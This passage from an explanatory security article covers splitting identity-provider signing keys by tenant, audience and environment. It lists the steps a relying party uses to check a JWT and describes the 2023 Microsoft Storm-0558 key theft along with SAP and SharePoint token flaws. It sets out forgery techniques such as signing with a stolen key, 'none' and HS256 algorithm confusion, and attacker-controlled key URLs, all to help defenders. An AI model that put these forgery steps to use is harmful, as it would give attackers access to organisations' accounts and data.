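# Partitioning token-signing keys by tenant, audience and environment

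## Tokens, signing keys and what a stolen key can do

An identity provider is a service that checks who a user or program is and then issues a token, a signed statement that lets the user or program into another system without a separate login. Workplace single sign-on uses tokens, as do many calls between cloud services. The identity provider signs each token with a private cryptographic key called a token-signing key. Anyone who gets a copy of this key can create their own tokens with valid signatures.

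A provider can sign tokens for all its customers and applications with one key, or it can partition its keys by customer, application or separately run copy of the service, so that a thief gains less from any one key. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) asked cloud providers to give every key the lowest reasonable scope. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* that the final text of September 2026 keeps this request, though following it is voluntary. The SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 and the theft of a Microsoft consumer signing key, disclosed in 2023, prompted the guidance. Attackers used the stolen Microsoft key to take more than 60,000 emails from a single US agency.

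### One sign-in

Fennick is an invented company that develops an AI model and rents it to other organisations. A nurse at Marsh Hospital, one of its customers, opens Files, the Fennick application where the hospital keeps its documents. Files stores no passwords, so it sends the nurse's browser to Fennick's identity provider, along with the application's name and a nonce, a random value that Files generated for this sign-in. The identity provider looks up the login policy for Files and prompts the nurse for a password and a one-time code from the nurse's phone. If both are right, it writes and signs a short list of statements about the nurse and returns it to the browser, which passes it to Files. Files checks the signature and the contents, then opens the hospital's folders.

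Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe much the same sequence in six steps. A program signs in in a similar way but proves its identity with a machine credential instead of a password.

Files is the relying party in this exchange, the application that accepts a token and grants access based on it. It never receives the password or the code. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), the US federal standard, includes in its definition of federation that the relying party lets a person in without directly verifying the person's authenticators.

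### What a token contains

The nurse's token is a JSON Web Token, a compact format that Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, describe as widely deployed for identity and much else. It travels as one long string in three parts: a header, a set of statements known as claims, and the signature. A simple encoding makes the string safe to put in a web address. The encoding hides nothing, and anyone who holds the token can turn the first two parts back into readable text:

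```
Header
{
  "alg": "RS256",
  "kid": "fennick-key-07"
}

Claims
{
  "iss": "https://login.fennick.example/commercial",
  "sub": "24817",
  "aud": "files",
  "tenant": "marsh-hospital",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "auth_time": 1796461190,
  "amr": ["pwd", "otp"],
  "nonce": "n-7Qx2Lm90"
}
```

In the header, `alg` gives the signature method and `kid`, the key identifier, is a public label for the key that made the signature.

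The first claim, `iss`, is the issuer, the name (usually a URL) under which an identity provider issues tokens. One provider may run several issuers, and Fennick has one for its commercial service, one for government customers and one for testing. The subject, `sub`, is the nurse's account number with that issuer. The audience, `aud`, is the relying party that should accept the token, here only Files. `tenant` is the customer organisation, one of several that share the service. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, 09:00 and 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970. `auth_time` records that the nurse logged in ten seconds before the token was ready, and `amr` records that the login used a password and a one-time code. The `nonce` is the random value from the start of the sign-in, which Files compares with its own copy to stop anyone replaying an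 old token.

The tenant field is the least standardised of these. The example uses the sign-in standard OpenID Connect, whose specification, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), requires issuer, subject, audience, expiry and time of issue in every identity token. It also defines the other claims in the example, except the tenant. A provider may add its own claims, but a relying party must ignore any it does not understand, so an application that does not support Fennick's tenant field will ignore it without raising an error. NHIMG, a site about the identities of software and machines, likewise notes that no single standard yet governs how to tie a token to a tenant.

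Many workplaces still use SAML assertions, an older XML format. They hold comparable fields and depend on a signature in the same way, and the word "token" covers them too. Tokens also serve different purposes. An identity token describes a login, an access token grants access to a particular application or programming interface (API), and a program can exchange a refresh token for new tokens when the old ones expire.

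### Signing and checking

Fennick keeps each signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. To sign a token, its identity provider runs the header and claims through a hash function, which reduces any text to a short digest, and computes the signature from the digest and the signing key. Files recomputes the digest from the token it receives and uses the verification key to check the signature against it. If anyone has altered even one character of the tenant field in transit, the check fails. Publishing the verification key is safe because it cannot be used to sign tokens.

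Some systems sign and check tokens with the same secret. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against this because it makes keys harder to replace and protect; every application that can check such a token can also forge one. They acknowledge that, done properly, this approach has the advantage of requiring a different secret for each pairing of identity provider and relying party, so the loss of one secret exposes only one pairing. With public verification keys, a provider can use a single signing key for any number of applications, which is convenient but can leave all of them dependent on that key.

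Each issuer lists its verification keys in a key set, a file at a known web address. (SAML systems use a metadata document instead.) The key set often holds more than one key, because Fennick occasionally replaces its signing key, and tokens signed with the old and new keys then circulate together for a while. Files uses the key identifier in the token's header to find the right key. Relying parties have to fetch the file over an authenticated connection, since an attacker who could add a key to the set could forge tokens without stealing Fennick's key. To withdraw a key, Fennick deletes it from the set, and relying parties stop accepting it once they have fetched the new version.

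Files never checks with the identity provider that it issued this token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call such a design stateless. It handles heavy traffic well and works between organisations, but it is somewhat less secure because there is no central record of logins for an application to consult.

### Why a forger needs no password

Suppose someone has copied Fennick's signing key. The forger opens Files in an ordinary browser, and Files redirects the browser to the login page with a fresh nonce. The forger writes a token instead of logging in, taking the key identifier from the public key set and the nonce from the redirect. The subject is the account number of the hospital's finance director, which the forger has to find out, though account numbers are rarely secret. The forger lists a password and a one-time code under `amr`, signs the token with the stolen key, and delivers it to Files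 as if it had come from the login page. Files runs the same check it ran for the nurse and finds the signature valid.

The identity provider checked the nurse's password and phone before it wrote the token. A forger skips that check, so a better second factor at the login page doesn't prevent the forgery. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount that the SolarWinds attackers took over administrator accounts on Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft's login server for workplaces, exposed the signing certificates and forged SAML assertions that bypassed multifactor authentication.

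The claims in a token don't limit the forger either. In a genuine token, the audience field stops the nurse, or a thief who has copied the token, from using it in another application. But the forger writes the fields before signing them, and with the same key can set the audience to `console` and the tenant to `oriel-bank`. Mascellino reports that the final NIST guidance requires access systems to reject any token without an explicit audience. This is a sound rule against the misuse of genuine tokens, but it doesn't stop a forger, who can fill in the field.

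However, the forger cannot choose which verification keys a relying party accepts. If the applications that hold Oriel Bank's data do not accept the stolen key for the bank's tokens, they will reject any forged token for the bank signed with that key, whatever claims it contains.

A forger who has stolen a signing key faces other obstacles. In a common variant of OpenID Connect, the browser carries only a short code, which the relying party exchanges for the token directly with the identity provider. OpenID Connect Core (Sakimura et al.) lets the relying party skip the signature check in this case, because the encrypted connection already establishes where the token came from. A forger who has only the signing key cannot insert a token into that exchange. Applications can also consider the device and network a request comes from and reject a correctly signed token if either is unexpected.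 However, APIs commonly accept the access token directly from the caller, so a forger can present a forged one there.

### Stolen tokens, stolen keys and misused signing services

News reports of "token theft" can refer to any of three events, and they differ a great deal in how much the attacker gains.

If malware on the nurse's laptop copies the nurse's token, the thief can act as the nurse in Files until ten o'clock. The thief cannot change a claim without invalidating the signature. The final guidance limits identity and access tokens to one hour, which restricts how long a thief can use them, although a stolen refresh token can last longer. Partitioning the signing keys does not protect against this kind of theft.

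An attacker who steals the signing key itself can forge a valid token for any user whose tokens it signs, at any time and from any computer. The identity provider takes no part in the forgery, so its logs don't record it. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo calls attacks with a compromised signing key much more challenging to detect and deal with. The remedy is to revoke the key, which also invalidates every genuine token it has signed. If all of a provider's customers share one key, they all lose their tokens at once.

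An attacker may also misuse a signing service without obtaining the key. Careful providers keep the key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and does not release the key. An attacker who takes over the software that sends those requests can get any claims signed. Galluzzo and Regenscheid treat this exposure of cryptographic functions as a threat alongside the copying of keys. The attacker can sign only while inside the provider's systems, where each request can leave a record. Even after removing the attacker, the provider may have to withdraw the key, because the attacker could have requested tokens that stay valid for years. Partitioning helps only if the software that signs for the hospital cannot also request signatures with the bank's key.

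### Partitions and blast radius

A shared global key is one signing key, or one small set of keys, that relying parties accept for all of a provider's tenants and applications. A partition is a set of tenants, audiences or environments served by one signing key that is valid nowhere else. Separate keys create partitions only if relying parties reject each key outside its own set. If Fennick signs the hospital's tokens with one key and the bank's with another, but Files accepts either key for either customer, a thief with the hospital's key can still forge tokens for the bank. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that a provider must scope each key to something like a single tenant, a customer or a set of customers, and that a key made for one segment must not be usable outside it.

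Customers have little control over any of this. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, lists protecting signing keys and issuing tokens securely among the cloud provider's duties, while customers configure the service and manage access. Marsh Hospital can require long passwords, but it cannot decide how many other organisations share the key that signs its staff's tokens.

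Fennick has four tenants: Marsh Hospital, Oriel Bank, a government body called the Harbour Agency, and its own staff. It runs four applications. Assistant is the chat service, Files holds documents, and Console is where administrators manage accounts. The weight store holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Only staff, and the servers that run the model under staff accounts, may use it. Fennick runs separate copies of all four applications in three environments: a commercial one for the hospital and the bank, a government cloud for the agency, and a test system with made-up customer data. Its staff work in all three. At first, a single global key signs every token.

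| Axis | Fennick's divisions | Field in the token | Keys if Fennick splits on this axis alone | What the thief of one key can forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | hospital, bank, agency, staff | `tenant` | 4 | tokens for anyone in one organisation, for every application it uses |
| Audience | Assistant, Files, Console, weight store | `aud` | 4 | tokens for any organisation's users, for one application |
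| Environment | commercial, government, test | `iss` | 3 | tokens for any user and application in one environment |

Fennick could also split on all three axes together. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations, but only 21 occur, because each customer uses three applications in one environment and the staff use four applications in all three.

The blast radius of a key is everything an attacker can reach by forging tokens with it, including through further tokens obtained with the forged ones. It can extend well beyond the key's partition. Suppose Fennick keeps one key per application and a thief steals the key for Console. No other application accepts tokens signed with that key, but the thief can forge an administrator's token for Console and use it to create an account at Marsh Hospital with a known password. When the thief logs in to that account, the identity provider issues a genuine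 token for Files, signed with the Files key, even though the thief never had that key. Splitting keys by tenant leaves a similar gap if Fennick's support engineers are allowed to open any customer's documents, because whoever steals the staff key can pose as one of them.

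## How a relying party confines a key to its partition

Only the software that checks tokens enforces a partition. Signature verification doesn't depend on the tenant, so a token for Oriel Bank signed with Marsh Hospital's key is valid against the hospital's verification key. The Files application and every other application that holds the bank's data have to refuse that key for the bank's tokens.

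Separate keys are worse than one shared key if the relying party doesn't refuse tokens signed with another partition's key. Suppose Fennick replaces its global key with 21 keys, one for each combination of tenant, application and environment in use, but Files accepts any of the 21 for any token. A thief could then steal any of the 21 keys to get the same access to Files that the global key gave.

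### The check, step by step

Suppose instead that Fennick splits its keys by tenant and keeps a single issuer for its commercial service. The issuer's key set lists a verification key for the hospital, `marsh-01`, and one for the bank, `oriel-01`. Each customer reaches Files at its own web address, so Files knows whose documents a request is for before it reads the token. Fennick's engineers give Files these settings:

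```
issuer       https://login.fennick.example/commercial
key set      https://login.fennick.example/commercial/keys
algorithm    RS256
audience     files
marsh-01     may sign for marsh-hospital only
oriel-01     may sign for oriel-bank only
```

The last two lines change whenever Fennick replaces a key, so a provider would do better to publish them with the keys. Files then checks each token in seven steps, and skipping any of them lets some bad tokens through.

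1. Take the expected issuer from the settings, and reject the token if its `iss` claim differs by even one character. If Files instead goes to whatever issuer the token names, a forger can set up an issuer, publish a key set there and sign with a key that never belonged to Fennick.
2. Load the key set of that issuer and no other. If Files keeps the test system's keys in the same list, a thief with a test key can sign a token that names the commercial issuer.
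3. Use the key identifier in the header to pick one key from the set, and reject the token if none matches. If Files tries every key until one fits, a forger with the hospital's key can write `oriel-01` in the header. The hospital's key fits, and any later check that goes by the identifier will treat the token as the bank's.
4. Use the algorithm in the settings, whatever the header contains. Sheffer and colleagues describe two forgeries that work on software that follows the header. In one, the header gives the algorithm as "none", and some libraries then accept the token with no signature at all. In the other, the forger changes RS256 to HS256, a method that signs and checks with one shared secret, and some libraries then use the public verification key as the secret. Anyone can download that key and sign with it.
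5. Verify the signature with the key from step 3. Without this, any text in the right format passes.
6. Confirm that this key may sign for this issuer and this tenant. Without this, a thief with the hospital's key can forge tokens for the bank.
7. Check that the audience is `files`, that the tenant claim matches the customer whose documents the request is for, and that the token has not expired. If Files skips the tenant comparison, a thief with the hospital's key can forge an honest-looking hospital token, which passes step 6, and use it to ask for the bank's folders. Skipping the audience or the expiry mostly helps people who have copied genuine tokens, since a forger can fill in both fields correctly.

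Widely used software gets these steps wrong. In July 2026 the security company Rapid7 (2026) and Microsoft disclosed a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. It let an attacker act as any site user or administrator without logging in. Rapid7's *Microsoft SharePoint JWT Token Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-55040)* (2026) traces the flaw to four weaknesses in the token check, two of which correspond to steps 5 and 6. SharePoint used a label in the token to find a trusted certificate, but never used that certificate to verify the token's signature. It then searched its registered token services for one that used the certificate and, when it found none, accepted the token's issuer anyway. An attacker didn't need to steal any key. According to MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, *CVE-2026-55040* (2026), the US cybersecurity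 agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are exploiting by 18 August, five weeks after the disclosure.

The second of those mistakes is easy to make in step 6. If a programmer writes the step as a search for a conflict ("reject if this key belongs to somebody else"), it lets through every key that has no entry. The step has to reject those keys too.

### Two tenants and two keys

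A thief has copied the hospital's signing key and wants the bank's documents. We can compare how two versions of Files respond. The first follows all seven steps. The second pools both verification keys in one list, accepts a signature that fits either key, and then checks audience, tenant and expiry as in step 7. The thief always writes the right issuer and audience and a future expiry time, but can vary the key identifier, the tenant claim and the web address.

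| Key identifier | Tenant claim | Where the thief sends the token | Files with all seven steps | Files with pooled keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `marsh-01` | `oriel-bank` | the bank's address | rejects at step 6 | accepts |
| `oriel-01` | `oriel-bank` | the bank's address | rejects at step 5 | accepts |
| `marsh-01` | `marsh-hospital` | the bank's address | rejects at step 7 | rejects at step 7 |
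| `marsh-01` | `marsh-hospital` | the hospital's address | accepts | accepts |

The token in the top row passes the first five steps because the issuer is correct, `marsh-01` is in that issuer's key set, the algorithm is RS256 and the signature is valid. Only the rule that `marsh-01` may not sign for the bank stops it. Without that rule, the token would also pass step 7, because the thief wrote into it the tenant that matches the bank's address.

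The bottom row shows that the thief can get the hospital's documents whichever version Fennick runs. The partition protects only the bank's documents.

Ordinary tests won't distinguish the two versions, because both accept every genuine token and reject altered ones. They differ only when a valid signature comes from the wrong tenant's key, and Fennick's identity provider never issues a token like that. A tester has to create one, using the hospital's key to sign a token that carries the bank's name, and confirm that every application rejects it.

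### What the standards require

The general rule comes from RFC 8725, which Sheffer and colleagues published in February 2020. An application that receives a token with an issuer claim must confirm that the signing key belongs to that issuer, and must reject the token otherwise. The draft revision of July 2026 keeps this rule. Its additions deal with other attacks, such as writing "none" as "noNE" to get past a list of forbidden algorithm names, or sending a compressed token that fills the recipient's memory when it expands. The draft also requires software to use each key with exactly one algorithm (step 4). If an issuer serves several relying parties, each must reject a token that does not name it as an audience.

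Sheffer and colleagues leave it to each application to determine which keys an issuer owns. Applications usually start from the issuer's name, a web address where a metadata document gives the location of the key set. OpenID Connect Discovery, which specifies this document, requires the issuer name inside it to be identical to the name used to find it and to the `iss` claim in the issuer's identity tokens. A relying party that starts from an issuer name in its own settings can therefore find the keys without taking any address from the token.

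The rule that a key must belong to the issuer does not mention tenants. In the example, `marsh-01` and `oriel-01` both belong to Fennick's commercial issuer, so the pooled version of Files follows the rule and still accepts a token signed with the hospital's key for the bank's documents. Galluzzo and Regenscheid go further in their guidance for US federal systems, which requires a relying party to establish that a signature is both correct and appropriate for the environment where it is presented. In their list of threats, they also recommend checking that the signature's scope covers the target system, but they do not prescribe how.

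A provider that puts many tenants behind one issuer therefore depends on every relying party to add a check that the general standard doesn't spell out. It can avoid this by giving each tenant a separate issuer. If the bank's tokens came from `https://login.fennick.example/oriel-bank`, Files would take that name from its settings for the bank's address, load the bank's key set, and find no `marsh-01` there. Software that follows the ordinary rule would then reject the forged token at step 3 without the extra check. However, every relying party that serves many customers would have to keep track of many issuers and key sets.

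### Pooled key sets

Relying parties pool keys to avoid that burden. An application open to thousands of organisations can fetch one list instead of thousands. Microsoft offers a "common" key list for this purpose and describes it as more efficient in its access token documentation. The list is safe because each key has an `issuer` field that limits where the key is valid.

Microsoft's sample list has three keys, each with an issuer field. For one key, the field holds the fixed issuer for personal Microsoft accounts, and a relying party may use that key only for tokens whose `iss` claim matches the issuer exactly. For the other two, it holds a template, `https://login.microsoftonline.com/{tenantid}/v2.0`. A relying party may use these keys for any organisation, provided that the token's `iss` claim matches the template once the organisation's tenant ID replaces the placeholder. After finding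 the key by its identifier, the application has to compare its issuer field with the token's issuer and reject the token if they don't match. This check is step 6, using settings published next to the keys.

The field keeps the personal-account key away from organisations' data, but it does not separate one organisation from another. Someone who stole one of the two template keys could write any organisation's tenant ID into a token and make the issuer match. Organisations that rely on such a key in the common list therefore all share one partition.

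The protection also depends on software reading the `issuer` field. RFC 7517, the standard for key sets, does not define this field and requires software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise. A general-purpose library that loads the common list may therefore drop the limits without any error and treat the three keys as interchangeable. Microsoft's own library includes the check, but developers who write their own validation code have to know to add it. Microsoft's instructions cover only applications that customers register, since its own APIs can have different validation rules. In 2023 its email service let attackers use a stolen personal-account key to get into organisations' mailboxes.

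### Issuer names matched by pattern

Fennick's issuers all begin with `https://login.fennick.example` and end in `commercial`, `government` or `test`. A developer who wants the same code to run in every environment might have Files accept any issuer that begins with that text. The commercial copy of Files would then also accept the test issuer and load its keys to check its tokens. This satisfies the rule in RFC 8725, because each key matches its issuer. But a thief with a test key could sign tokens for the bank, and test systems often have weaker protection.

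The same pattern also accepts addresses that outsiders control. `https://login.fennick.example.intruder.example` starts with the required text but belongs to whoever owns `intruder.example`. That person can publish a key set there and sign tokens without stealing a key.

OpenID Connect Core rules this out by requiring the issuer's name to match the `iss` claim exactly. The metadata for Microsoft's common list contains a template instead of a name, so an exact match is impossible at first. Microsoft tells developers to fill in the template with the ID of the tenant that the current request is for, and then to check that the result exactly matches the `iss` claim.

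The value of the comparison depends on where that tenant ID comes from. If it comes from the request, as with the bank's web address, the comparison ties the token to the bank. If it comes from the token's own tenant claim, the comparison shows only that two fields in the token agree, and a forger can write both. Microsoft's sample code for checking the key takes the tenant ID from the token. It then compares the issuer with one that the developer has allowed, but the developer can set the allowed issuer to a wildcard, which accepts every organisation.

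A wildcard can be the right setting for an application that any organisation may join. The application must then separate customers when it looks up data, and Microsoft requires that lookup to include the tenant ID. An account number alone isn't enough, because the same number can identify different people in different organisations. Suppose Files found documents by account number only, and the bank's treasurer had number 30551. A thief with the hospital's key could forge a hospital token for account 30551, pass every check on the key, and open the treasurer's documents.

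Microsoft also asks such applications to confirm that the tenant ID is a GUID, a long identifier in a fixed format. This keeps slashes and other stray text out of the web address the software builds from the ID.

### Key locations taken from the token

The header of a JSON Web Token can include the web address of a key set in the `jku` field or of a certificate in the `x5u` field. A relying party that follows such an address doesn't need to know in advance where an issuer keeps its keys, but it also accepts keys from anyone. A forger can generate a key pair, publish the verification key on a website, put the key's address in the header and sign the token. The signature is valid, and Fennick's partitioning can't prevent the forgery because the forger uses none of Fennick's keys.

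Sheffer and colleagues recommend matching any such address against a list of permitted locations. They also warn that an attacker can use these fields to make a server send requests to machines inside its own network. The key identifier needs similar care, because an application that pastes it straight into a database query lets the forger run commands on the database.

Splitting keys by tenant makes it more tempting to take the key's address from the token itself. With one global key, a developer can copy the verification key into the application's settings once. With a key for each tenant, the application has to find out which key to fetch, and the token is the handiest place to look. The safe way is to work out the address from the application's own settings and the tenant the request is for. Microsoft considers it reasonable to fetch the keys again every 24 hours, so a relying party on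 that schedule can accept tokens signed with a stolen key for up to a day after the provider withdraws it.

The German software company SAP (2020) announced that each new subaccount, a separate area for a customer on its cloud platform, would get its own set of keys by default. Applications that used recent versions of certain SAP security libraries needed no changes. Developers had to change other applications to fetch the verification key from SAP's token service whenever they checked a token, instead of using the key stored in the application's settings.

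In September of that year, GitLab's *GMS-2020-37* (2020) recorded a flaw in the SAP Cloud SDK, a toolkit for building applications on SAP's platform. The toolkit's function for checking tokens would download the verification key from any web address, so an attacker could manipulate a token to make the function use a key of the attacker's choosing. It is unclear whether the switch to separate keys led to this flaw, but the flaw would have cancelled the switch's benefit in any application that relied on the function.

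A more serious case followed in December 2023, when SAP patched several flaws in its cloud security libraries, including CVE-2023-49583. In *Important Patch for SAP BTP Security Services Integration Libraries*, the security company Onapsis (2023) gives a severity score of 9.1 and explains that an attacker without an account could obtain any permission inside an affected application. Jürgen Adolf, a product expert at SAP, wrote that the company would not describe the problem in detail, so as not to help attackers. The closest thing to an explanation of the cause is the title of GitLab's *CVE-2023-50422* (2023), an entry on a related flaw in SAP's Java library: "Improper JWT Signature Validation". The title suggests a fault in the token check but doesn't identify the step, and the 2023 flaws may have had nothing to do with key locations.

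The flaws spread because applications share libraries. In January 2024, SAP (2024) listed CVE-2023-49583 again, this time in applications that customers had built with any of three SAP development tools. It also listed both that flaw and the Java flaw in another product, SAP Edge Integration Cell. Customers had to update the applications they had built, and until they did, an attacker could bypass the token check in them, even if each subaccount had its own keys.

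## Two failures of the boundary at Microsoft, 2023 and 2025

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read the email of US officials who were dealing with China. Microsoft intended the key to sign tokens only for personal accounts, such as Hotmail addresses, but Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, accepted the forged tokens.

The fullest account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector specialists, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It links the group responsible, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to the Chinese government.

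### What the group took

Microsoft traced the access back to 15 May 2023. It normally kept logs for 30 days, so the group may have started earlier. Staff at the State Department spotted unusual activity in its mailboxes on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. The department paid for a premium licence that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and its staff had written their own alerts using that log. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought that licence.

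The Board counts 22 organisations whose mailboxes the group entered, and 503 personal accounts of people connected to them. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and the Board lists 13 mailboxes there in its chronology. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, Congressman Don Bacon and four foreign government bodies. The group also took an unknown number of emails from several British organisations.

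The group could have taken far more. According to the Board, the stolen key and the flaw in Exchange Online together gave it access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets selectively, weighing what it wanted to know against the risk of detection.

Microsoft first assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices. On Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices and learned nothing from them. On 26 June, Microsoft found that the tokens were signed with a consumer key it had created in 2016, which meant the group was forging them.

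### Two sets of keys and one list

Microsoft designed its consumer identity system more than 20 years ago and later added another for organisations, first called Azure Active Directory and now Entra ID. Each system had its own signing keys, managed separately, so a thief with a consumer key should have been able to forge tokens only for personal accounts.

The stolen 2016 key should also have been out of use. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but ran into difficulties while strengthening the consumer key system. That year it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether, after a manual replacement led to a major outage. By 2023 Microsoft no longer signed tokens with the stolen key, but it still published the matching verification key, so relying parties continued to accept tokens signed with it. Wiz, a cloud security company, traced the key through archived copies of Microsoft's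 public key lists and reported in *Compromised Microsoft Key* that its certificate had expired on 4 April 2021.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how the separation between the two systems failed over several years. In September 2018 the company introduced the common key list for both systems because customers wanted applications that accepted both personal and work accounts. It updated its documentation to explain which keys were valid for which accounts. It also offered developers a library function that verified a token's signature but did not check whether the key was allowed to sign for the token's issuer. In 2022 Microsoft's mail systems switched to the common list. Their developers assumed that the library performed the whole check and did not add the missing part.

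From then on, Exchange Online skipped step 6 of the check above, which ties a key to an issuer and a tenant. The group could write a token for a State Department account and sign it with the consumer key. Exchange Online would find that key in the common list and confirm that the signature was valid.

The library's developers had relied on the documentation to get developers to check the issuer, while the mail developers relied on the library to do it. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* argues that documentation alone is a poor way to ensure a check is done. If Microsoft's own developers misunderstood the instructions, some of its customers may well have too. The update recommends that libraries perform critical checks by default, or warn developers who have left one out. Microsoft added the issuer check to its official library on 12 July 2023, nearly five years after it introduced the common list.

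The Board also found that Microsoft's services used several different libraries to verify tokens, which made it harder to implement the same check correctly in every service and complicated the repair. It recommends that a provider use the same libraries in all its services.

Separate keys did help the investigators. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), no Microsoft system signs an organisation's token with a consumer key, so every such token was obvious evidence of the group's activity. Investigators could search for that mismatch across both the consumer and enterprise systems. Exchange Online would have blocked the tokens if it had checked for the same mismatch when they arrived.

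Another flaw in the mail service made the stolen key more useful. Outlook's web version has an interface that issues access tokens for Exchange Online. The group used a forged token to obtain one of these, and could then present it to the same interface to get a new one. Some of the group's access therefore relied on tokens that Microsoft had issued. To shut the group out, Microsoft had to withdraw the key and cancel the credentials derived from it by clearing stored data in other systems.

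The reported dates of the key's withdrawal are not quite consistent. In the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before it recognised the forgery. Wiz found the verification key still in an archived public list from 27 June, so applications outside Microsoft may have accepted the key for some days longer.

### How the key got out

Nobody has established how the group obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider during the key's creation and the use of a quantum computer to break the cryptography. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the theft had happened.

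In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation that it later corrected. It wrote that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a timing bug had allowed the key into the crash dump, a snapshot of the crashed program. Staff had then moved the crash dump to a debugging environment on the company's ordinary network, according to the explanation. The group had broken into the account of an engineer who could reach that environment, and Microsoft called this the most probable route. On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found any crash dump containing the key, and that the timing bug affected whether a crash dump could leave the signing environment, not whether it contained the key.

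Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key leave the signing environment and that the group reached it through the engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board considers the question unresolved. It also criticises Microsoft for leaving its September explanation uncorrected for six months, although the company realised soon after publishing it that it was inaccurate.

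The group did break into the engineer's account. Microsoft believes that the group had infected the engineer's device before Microsoft bought the engineer's employer in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and in 2021 the group used the device to enter Microsoft's network, where it looked for documents about identity systems. No direct evidence links this intrusion to the theft of the key, but Microsoft connects them because it knows of no other time the group entered its network.

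This uncertainty matters for partitioning, because separate keys limit the damage only if a thief gets some but not all of them. Microsoft found that the theft did not affect its keys for organisations, but the Board considers it unresolved whether the group accessed other keys. If a single failure had exposed both sets of keys (a common-cause compromise), a working issuer check would not have protected the organisations.

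It is also unclear how long the group had the key, but Wiz points out that it could have been more than two years. Exchange Online switched to the common list only in 2022, so the group could not have used this route into organisations' mail before then. Microsoft suspects that the group found out by trial and error that the consumer key worked there. Wiz suggests that it may have read the library's public source code and guessed that some developers would leave out the check. Microsoft is confident that the group forged tokens only for its mail services, but Wiz questions whether Microsoft's logs go back far enough to rule out other services.

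### The same theft with the check in place

According to the Board, the theft would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other organisation if Exchange Online had checked the key's issuer. The group could still have read all 503 personal accounts, because the key was valid for them. Some of these accounts belonged to current and former government employees, and the FBI told Congressman Bacon that his personal email account was one of the 503.

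The key would also have opened applications other than email. Wiz worked out which types of application would have accepted it, and the answer depends mainly on which list of keys each one loaded:

- Applications for personal accounts trusted the key. They included Microsoft's own, such as OneDrive, and other companies' applications with a "Login with Microsoft" button.
- Applications for both personal and work accounts used the common list. A thief could impersonate their personal users, and also their work users if the developers had left out the issuer check.
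- Applications for work accounts at any organisation were safe if they used a separate list that Microsoft publishes for organisations. Some may have used the common list by mistake, since Microsoft's documentation was unclear about when to choose it.
- Applications for a single organisation used that organisation's list, which did not include the consumer key, so they were safe.

The Board recommends that cloud providers tie keys to individual customers, so that one stolen key exposes fewer customers. Separate keys for each tenant would have made little difference in this theft, because Microsoft treats all personal accounts as one tenant with a single ID, and the consumer key would have covered the same accounts. To reduce its reach, Microsoft would have had to divide consumers into groups and make each group's key invalid for the others. Wiz counted eight keys in the list for personal-account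 applications, but relying parties accepted the stolen one for every personal account.

Separate keys would have mattered much more if the group had stolen a key for organisations, because Microsoft marks those keys as valid for any organisation. The table compares the two thefts, assuming in each case that the thief wants to read email.

| Keys and check | What a thief with the consumer key can read | What a thief with an organisation key can read |
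|---|---|---|
| Organisations share keys, no issuer check (as in 2023) | all personal accounts and all organisations | all organisations |
| Organisations share keys, issuer check works | all personal accounts | all organisations |
| Each organisation has its own key, issuer check works | all personal accounts | one organisation |
| Each organisation has its own key, no issuer check | all personal accounts and all organisations | all organisations |

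The bottom row assumes that Exchange Online still takes every key from one common list. If it loaded only the keys of the organisation whose mailbox the caller wants to open, the forgery would fail even without the issuer check. The single-organisation applications in Wiz's analysis were safe from the key stolen in 2023 for this reason.

The Board says at least one major provider already follows each of the practices it recommends. Its closest examples of per-customer keys are Oracle, which requires every tenant to have its own key pair, and Amazon Web Services, which gives each user or role separate keys. Both companies use these keys to sign individual requests. This shows that a provider can manage keys for every customer, but it is weaker evidence that a provider can sign login tokens this way, because many different applications have to accept those tokens. The Board also asks the bodies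 behind OpenID Connect and SAML to cover key scope in their standards.

### A flaw that needed no stolen key

Two years later, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema crossed the boundary between tenants with a token that Microsoft itself had signed. In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), he describes requesting an Actor token in his own Entra ID test tenant. Microsoft's services use these tokens among themselves to act on behalf of users. He presented the token to Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing an organisation's accounts and settings, in a request that named a different test tenant. He expected a refusal, but the interface accepted the token and he could read the other tenant's data.

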